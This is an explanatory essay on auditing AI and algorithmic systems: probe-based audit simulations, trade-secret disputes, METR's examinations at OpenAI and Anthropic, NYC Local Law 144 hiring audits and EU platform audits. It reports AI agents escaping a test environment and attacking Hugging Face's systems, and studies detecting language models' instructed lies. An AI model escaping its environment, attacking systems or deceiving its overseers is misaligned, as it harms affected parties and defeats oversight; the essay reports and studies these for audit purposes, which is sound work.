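Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which several teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions failed. Results like this led many people to treat access to a model's internals as the main issue in auditing. Casper and colleagues stated that position in the title of a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

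### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues tested how far this holds when the auditor's other resources vary too. They simulated auditors with varying access to a model, numbers of queries and computing power. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer an audit question from whatever information the researchers allow it. They measured computing power by the probe's number of parameters, or adjustable values.

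The probe first has to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\big|$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for a person *x*, *A* is the person's group, and 𝔼 means the average. If a lender's model predicts an average repayment probability of 0.62 for men and 0.54 for women, the gap is 0.08.

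Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with deliberately different gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models and tested it on 253 others. The probe could send each model between 4 and 100 queries. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the model's three hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

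More queries cut the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Full access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the true fairness gap is 0.08, an estimate with an error of 0.10 is useless, so whether the audit is worth doing could depend on the number of queries. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

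In the manipulation task, a developer secretly answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor might ask about a 58-year-old applicant and receive the model's decision on a similar applicant aged 35. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute so that it reversed the prediction but was otherwise hard to detect. They trained 1,500 small models for this task and measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

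A probe given only the predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had, because an "approve" for the wrong person looks the same as one for the right person. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from dependable.

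The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from an existing dataset in which the models were told either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered that question correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and was trained on 100 to 3,000 conversations.

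| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many conversations almost made up for not having access to the hidden layers. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The extra conversations added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 conversations.

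The results behind these averages varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which enough extra data could replace access to the hidden layers. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of Gemma might therefore require too little access for audits of Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can negotiate over resources as a package. If a bank refuses to open its model, the auditor could ask for 50,000 test queries instead of 500. Black-box access may be nearly enough for measuring a fairness gap, contrary to the blanket claim that it is insufficient.

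However, the fairness result assumes honest answers, and the manipulation result shows that an auditor who sees only predictions cannot verify this. A developer that controls the channel through which the auditor sends queries could fake a fair model. The auditor can reduce this risk without seeing the model's internals by posing as an ordinary customer or by analysing decisions made about real people. If neither is possible, the case for deeper access is much stronger, even in a fairness audit.

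### What the simulations leave out

The researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor usually does not. Training the probes to detect lies required examples already labelled as lies or honest replies. When Goyal and colleagues tried the trained probes on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it normally would, the probes did no better than guessing (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral).

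Extra training conversations sometimes made probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, lowering the score of those with access to hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie, which may include traces of the instruction to deceive. A company could therefore give full access to an auditor whose detector works well in the laboratory but misses the lies that matter.

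The fairness and manipulation models had only five inputs each, far fewer than a commercial credit model has. Some results are the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with a single attempt would probably do worse. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a minimum for what is achievable. They present the three tasks as illustrations and do not claim that other audits would follow the same curves.

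The simulations also measure access only by how much of the model's calculation the auditor can see. They do not cover source code, training data, internal documents or interviews, which Goyal and colleagues leave to future work. In two of the best-known disputes over trade secrecy, this kind of material revealed the faults.

### Trade secrecy in two American cases

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to match suspects to DNA from difficult crime-scene samples, such as those containing DNA from several people. According to Matthews, defence experts asked for years to see the program's source code without success. A court eventually allowed one review under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it.

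The expert found poor software quality and an undisclosed method that discarded data that could have helped the defence. The findings were serious enough that the expert's report was released unredacted, and the news organisation ProPublica posted the source code online. A black-box test would probably have missed the problem. An outsider who submits DNA samples and receives match statistics cannot tell that the program ignored part of a sample unless they already suspect it and can calculate the right answer independently.

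In Idaho, it took a lawsuit to obtain the formula that had reduced Medicaid benefits for adults with developmental disabilities. Three kinds of fault emerged, and each required different material to detect. Finding the incorrect input data required comparing individual records with the facts, finding the undisclosed problems with internal testing required the developers' own files, and finding the statistical flaws required the formula itself. An auditor given only the formula would have missed the first two.

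Both secrets protected work done for public bodies, and neither New York's medical examiner nor Idaho's Medicaid programme had competitors. Matthews argues that intellectual property should reward good ideas, not shield an organisation from embarrassing results. Where a decision can send someone to prison or cut their care, a public agency could avoid the dispute by refusing to buy or build software that it cannot open to the other side's expert.

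### Companies' reasons for restricting access

Private developers have better arguments for withholding information. Goyal and colleagues list the exposure of trade secrets and personal data as the main risks of giving auditors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. For example, if a model that millions of people use has a security flaw, an auditor should see it before the public does.

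These are better reasons to control what an auditor passes on than to keep the auditor out. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders with ordinary query access can already infer a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, train a rival model on its answers or find ways round its safeguards. A company that sells such access to any paying customer has already accepted much of the risk. A vetted auditor who works on the company's premises and signs a confidentiality agreement adds comparatively little risk.

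The ACM committees would likewise let an organisation restrict access to qualified people, but not prevent scrutiny. The FST review shows this can work, since the expert read the code before it became public. The committees say little about who decides which people are qualified. If the vendor decides, it can reject every expert who has criticised it. A court or regulator should make that choice, as already happens in the EU when a company cites trade secrecy to resist an individual's request.

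### The investigation at OpenAI

The largest AI developers now give outside examiners access, mostly on terms that the developers negotiate themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a Redwood Research researcher who worked with them under contract. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

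The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance, including which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The report therefore does not establish whether such an incident could happen again.

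METR had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. For most of the investigation, its researchers worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 records chosen by a much simpler search. METR says the return visits significantly expanded and revised its report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but an auditor should draw the sample because a less forthcoming company could have stopped after two days.

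The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff, but had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no case in which the model lied about the evidence, but could not rule this out. An auditor in this position would do better to have a competitor's model repeat at least part of the analysis, if the company's confidentiality terms allow it.

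OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, as METR acknowledges. An evaluator that needs permission for future investigations has a reason to be lenient. METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and its researchers knew that a report could discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

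A legal power to investigate would remove that pressure. American air-crash investigators do not need an airline's consent, so they do not have to worry about being invited back. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet that definition.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic

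METR had much more time at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. Again, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

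METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see only part of the basis for this estimate. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

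The terms did let METR reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent editing because readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's account of the missing material.

The formal terms alone do not show how much a company will hide. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter conditions in an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication, and the reviewers saw only the company's internal report, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The later assessment was redacted much more heavily, probably because its reviewers had far better access and saw more that was worth keeping secret.

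| METR's examination | What the examiners saw | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 records of agents' activity, nine researchers | Could redact non-public information, but not the broad scope and terms |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto publication or redact anything, but redacted nothing |
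| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) argued that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had drawn too much from a small staff survey. The relationship continued, and in October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

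Anthropic argues that this arrangement lets evaluators examine what the public cannot and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, doubts that outsiders' conclusions are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She therefore considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, and she argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

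Her argument is persuasive for this kind of risk. Investors can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice because the accounting rules are public and other accountants know how to apply them. When experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence, withholding it keeps readers from seeing that disagreement. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is fair, but the company could let a second evaluator with no ties to METR read the unredacted report and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would take more staff time but disclose nothing to rivals.

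### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December.

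By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for building technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027, it should have basic in-house standards for those safeguards. It will also try to convene a committee of independent board members by then to check whether it keeps its promises.

The pledges are voluntary, carry no penalty and set no deadline for completing an audit. Desai notes that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would gain from stricter definitions, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the commitments.

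The companies can still use their contracts to fill the gap. A strong contract would let the auditor choose the samples and question staff directly. It would bar the auditor from selling the company other services and require the published report to list every topic the company excluded or redacted. But a company could also meet the December deadline with a short agreement that pays a firm with no experience of testing language models to read the safety policy.

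## Carrying out an audit and judging whether it was good enough

A firm that reads a safety policy and a firm that tests a model on thousands of cases can both call their work an audit. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, judge audits by five stages, which they take from an earlier framework by Ojewale and others. The auditor decides what to examine (scope) and what counts as acceptable (standard), gathers evidence (performance analysis), decides what follows from it (judgement), and reports it so that others can check it (communication). In an audit of recruitment software, the stages might look like this:

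| Stage | Main choice | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether to test the software alone or also the cut-off score and the recruiters who use it | The auditor tests only the software |
| Standard | Which results would count as unacceptable | Nobody sets a limit before seeing the results |
| Performance analysis | Which cases to test, and how many | The cases are too few, too easy or merely convenient |
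| Judgement | Whether the results are acceptable and what the employer must change | The auditor lists results and draws no conclusion |
| Communication | What an outsider needs in order to check the work | The published summary omits the data |

### Five audits of DNA software

Jin and colleagues used the stages to examine how crime laboratories test probabilistic genotyping software, which analyses difficult DNA samples. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. A laboratory has to run its own tests before using the software in criminal cases.

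In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting a program's results.

Jin and colleagues found five public test reports, all for a program called STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, which had earlier developed FST, and the others came from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. On a generous reading, all five complied with ASB 018, but they fell short of the board's aims at every stage.

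The board wanted laboratories to test the analyst together with the program, because the analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample and a wrong estimate can distort the result. But ASB 018 defines the system as "software, or software and hardware", and its only instruction on wrong estimates is that laboratories "consider" their effect. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number of people, which nobody knows in a real case. New York used its analysts' estimates in its 2021 tests, and the estimates were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. The New York laboratory also wrote that trained analysts would notice and correct certain errors, but it did not test whether they do.

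ASB 018 defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the program had performed as expected. A defence lawyer might consider a false positive rate of 1.3 percent far too high. Maryland had set no limit in advance, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

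The amount of testing varied just as much, because ASB 018 requires "sufficient studies" without setting a minimum or asking laboratories to justify how many they ran. To check whether repeated runs give similar answers, Maryland used one sample containing DNA from four people, while New York used eight samples, each containing DNA from two to five people. Palm Beach relied partly on its tests of an older version. In all five reports, the laboratories measured accuracy only on DNA from a single person, which is among the easiest kinds to analyse, although ASB 018 also treats simple two-person mixtures as suitable.

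None of the laboratories called any result unacceptable. In an earlier report, New York wrote that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado responded to several false negatives by advising analysts to "exhibit caution". The board had intended the tests to show which kinds of DNA sample a laboratory should not analyse with the program, but no laboratory used the errors it found to set such a limit. ASB 018 mentions "limitations" repeatedly without defining them or requiring anyone to list them.

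The published reports are also hard to check. Laboratories described their test samples as "varying" in the amount and proportions of DNA, often without giving the ranges. One New York report plotted several false positives on a chart but did not give their exact values. ASB 018 requires laboratories to document their tests, but its wording is softer ("it is incumbent upon") on keeping the results for outsiders to examine.

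The study covers five reports out of perhaps a hundred, and their similarities partly reflect a template supplied by STRmix's developer. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the laboratories. Two of the researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. These limits are reasons not to generalise about every laboratory, but readers can check the loose wording themselves.

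Laboratories had completed three of the five reports before ASB 018 existed. This earlier work could still pass, which suggests the standard required little that laboratories were not already doing. A stricter standard could require each laboratory to write down, before testing, which samples it will analyse and what error rate it will accept, without setting the same error limit for everyone. Jin and colleagues also recommend involving people such as defence lawyers in drafting standards, since laboratories have an interest in flexible ones.

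### The impact ratio in a hiring audit

Audits of recruitment software usually rely on one statistic, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer's software selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women for interview, the rates are 0.30 and 0.225, so the impact ratio for women is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

Under a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is generally evidence of adverse impact. The employer's ratio is just below that threshold, and would have been exactly 0.80 if the software had selected three more women. The auditor therefore needs to know how much chance could have changed the result.

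The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}-\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{60}-\frac{1}{200}}\approx 0.17$$

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −0.621 to 0.045, which corresponds to ratios of about 0.54 to 1.05. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to none.

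With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.68 to 0.83. It no longer includes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But it still includes 0.80, so the auditor cannot say with confidence whether the software's true ratio is above or below the four-fifths threshold. Determining that would take about 5,300 applicants in each group.

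With only a few hundred applicants, an auditor who reports "0.75, fail" or "0.82, pass" without a confidence interval is claiming more than the data can support. An uncertain result doesn't clear the employer. If there are too few applicants for a firm answer, the auditor can combine several years of decisions made with the same version of the software, or check which criteria lower women's scores and whether the job requires those criteria.

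### What the ratio leaves out

The calculation excludes applicants who do not state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, devised a way to show how much this could matter. Suppose another 40 people applied to the same employer without stating their sex, and all of them were women. The selection rate for women would then lie between two extremes, depending on whether the software rejected or selected all 40:

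$$\frac{45}{200+40}\;\le\;\text{women's selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{45+40}{200+40}$$

Dividing by the men's rate of 0.30 gives an impact ratio from about 0.63 to 1.18. This range rests on an extreme assumption, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. The employer already knows how many of the 40 the software selected and could narrow the range by publishing that number.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to audits published under Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants were missing sex or race data, and in several, more people were missing this data than were included. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants were missing data, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28 percent if those applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

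Pooling data from several employers can also hide a problem. Suppose the first employer's own ratio is 0.75, and at other employers the same software selected 600 of 2,000 men and 600 of 2,000 women. The combined figures are 660 of 2,200 men and 645 of 2,200 women, a ratio of 0.98, which the first employer could then publish instead of its own.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 over many applicants, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Software with a ratio of 0.75 might be measuring something the job requires. To check accuracy, the auditor would have to compare scores with how well people later did the job, but the employer doesn't have that information for applicants it rejected.

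Finally, the published ratio may not reflect how recruiters use the score. When software scores people instead of selecting them, auditors under Local Law 144 compare the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If recruiters interview only the 40 highest scorers, 25 men and 15 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should also report the ratio at that cut-off.

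The same number also matters more in some areas of law than in others. In lending, it has mattered less since the April 2026 amendment to Regulation B removed the effects test. In employment, Congress wrote a similar test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so agencies cannot remove it by amending a regulation. They can decline to enforce it, however, and an April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, and employers can defend their software by showing that it measures something the job requires.

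### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was one of the first laws in the United States to regulate AI in hiring. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and that they may ask for another selection process or an accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

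The mandatory audit consists mainly of selection or scoring rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. It does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 can publish it and keep using the tool under that law. The tool might still breach the city's anti-discrimination law, which a different body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

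Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets this to mean that the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* criticised the draft rule for defining covered tools too narrowly. An employer that says it gives the score and the interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider has almost no way to check the claim.

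Wright and colleagues searched for audits early on and found only 13 different reports. They called the lack of a posted audit "null compliance" because it does not prove a violation. The employer may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may not use such a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although more than 98 percent use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all of that software would count as a covered tool, but the gap is too wide to treat the posted audits as representative of hiring in the city.

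| What Gerchick and colleagues looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | Real applicants in 75 percent of reports, test data in 16 percent, unclear in 9 percent |
| Impact ratios below 0.80 | At least one in 53 percent of audits |
| Impact ratios above 1, which the law's definition rules out | At least one in 54 percent of audits |
| Date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | Missing from 86 percent of audits |
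| Job for which the employer used the tool | Missing from 62 percent of audits |

Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data that produced identical selection rates for every group. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's software that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the law allows employers to pool data, but a JetBlue applicant cannot tell how much of the audit concerns JetBlue.

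Auditors and vendors sometimes drew sweeping conclusions from such material. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version did not show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules, but the team released its dataset and code so that others can check the figures.

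### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller examined how well DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. In report 2024-N-6, published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper, the state's auditors reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential cases.

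These cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has formally ruled on them, so all 17 are suspected breaches. Even so, DCWP's reviewers clearly missed a great deal. They had not followed the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

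Non-compliance could be far more widespread. The 32 companies came from lists of posted audits that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled, so neither the city's count nor the state's includes employers that should have posted an audit but didn't.

DCWP relied on complaints to find such employers but received only two during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The state's auditors tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

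Vilda Vera Mayuga, DCWP's commissioner at the time, had already described some of the difficulties to the City Council in June 2025. She said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints. That is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected candidates usually learn about the tool only if the employer gives notice, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to do so.

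In its response to the state, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate all the suspected breaches. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and benefits when companies expect stricter enforcement, but their account of these refusals is specific. The refusals matter more than the accepted recommendations because, without proactive checks, the city will continue to overlook employers that publish nothing.

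The agency has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. However, the agency's most prominent initiatives concern pricing, fees, subscriptions and customer service, and no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public.

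A City Council bill that Hoodline described in May 2026 would create an office to run a complaint portal, carry out public outreach and recommend enforcement. Local Law 25 of 2026 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A register of every covered tool would do more than either measure. If employers had to file an audit before using a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, officials could at least see which audits were overdue.

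### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a much broader audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

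| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, in the first instance | The European Commission, which designates the platforms |
| What the auditor assesses | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with the platform's duties under the Act and its commitments under codes of conduct |
| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
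| Duty after a poor result | None | Within a month, plan the recommended changes or justify refusing them |
| What the public sees | A summary | The report and the platform's response, without confidential material |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the law | $1,500 per violation per day | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |

Article 37 attaches stronger consequences to an audit's result than New York's law does. A platform that receives a negative audit opinion has to respond in writing, and the Commission can use the report in an investigation. An employer in New York can publish a poor impact ratio without explaining what, if anything, it will change.

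The standard is harder to apply, though. Platforms must assess the risks their services pose, such as those to elections and children's well-being, then take measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Suppose a video platform changes its recommendation system to show teenagers less material about extreme dieting. The auditor can check that the platform made the change. But judging whether it was effective requires a target, such as a certain reduction in how often teenagers see the material, and the Act does not set one. If the platform hasn't either, two competent auditors can examine the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts.

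Platforms also choose their auditors, subject to rules on independence, so auditors still have a commercial incentive to be lenient. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing model tests for common risks, which would make it easier to compare auditors' work.

### Whether audits change conduct

The best-known evidence that audits can improve a system comes from face analysis. In their 2018 study, Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies whose software they had tested. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, after all three had released new versions, and added software from Amazon and Kairos.

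| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women in the original test | Error rate in the repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Face++ | 34.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| IBM | 34.7 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 percent |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 percent |

The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that publicity pushed the three named companies to act, and that their gains did not just reflect improvement throughout the industry. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect and may have tuned their software to it. But the improvements were large and came without any legal order.

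Newer evidence from New York City is less encouraging. In 2023 state auditors criticised how the city governed its own use of AI. Three years later they found only modest progress, and the city still relied on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which is some progress but does not show that agencies use the tools any better.

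Local Law 144 has produced almost no evidence either way. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a matching report for 2024. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the same web address, overwriting the old one. Where both reports were available, the researchers often could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a better impact ratio might reflect a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

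The Comptroller's report may have changed DCWP itself, since the agency promised reforms and later gained staff and money. But a new mayor had also taken office and appointed a more combative commissioner, and that alone could explain the growth. The experiment in Gujarat, where factories cut pollution after their auditors became more independent, is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the factories at random.

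The face-analysis audit had advantages that most hiring audits lack. Outsiders named each company and published its clear failure, the companies could fix it by retraining a model, and the same test later showed whether they had. A hiring audit could copy much of this if the auditor repeated the same measurements every year, kept the old results online, and stated which version of the software each result came from.

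### Questions to ask about an audit report

Suppose an employer's website states: "An independent auditor has confirmed that our hiring software is free of bias. Its impact ratio for women is 0.92." A reader could ask the employer or the auditor the following questions:

- **Whose applicants were they?** If the auditor pooled several employers' data, the employer should publish its own ratio separately.
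- **How many people does the ratio cover?** If the software selected 11 of 40 women and 12 of 40 men, the ratio is 0.92, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.83.
- **How many applicants did not state their sex, and how many of them did the software select?**
- **Which version did the auditor test, and does the employer still use it?**
- **Where is the cut-off?** A ratio measured at the median says little about an employer that interviews only the top tenth.
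- **Did the auditor observe recruiters using the software?** They may ignore the score, or never open an application below the first page of results.
- **What result would have led the auditor to call the software biased, and did the auditor decide that before seeing the data?** If no result would have, the software could not have failed.
- **Which kinds of bias did the auditor examine?** A ratio for women cannot support a claim about disabled or older applicants.
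- **Is there evidence that the software picks people who do the job well?**
- **Who chose and paid the auditor, and what did the employer refuse to show?**
- **Can another auditor obtain enough data to repeat the calculation?**
- **What did the employer change because of the audit, and when will somebody test it again?**

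## Assigning responsibility among developers, deployers and users

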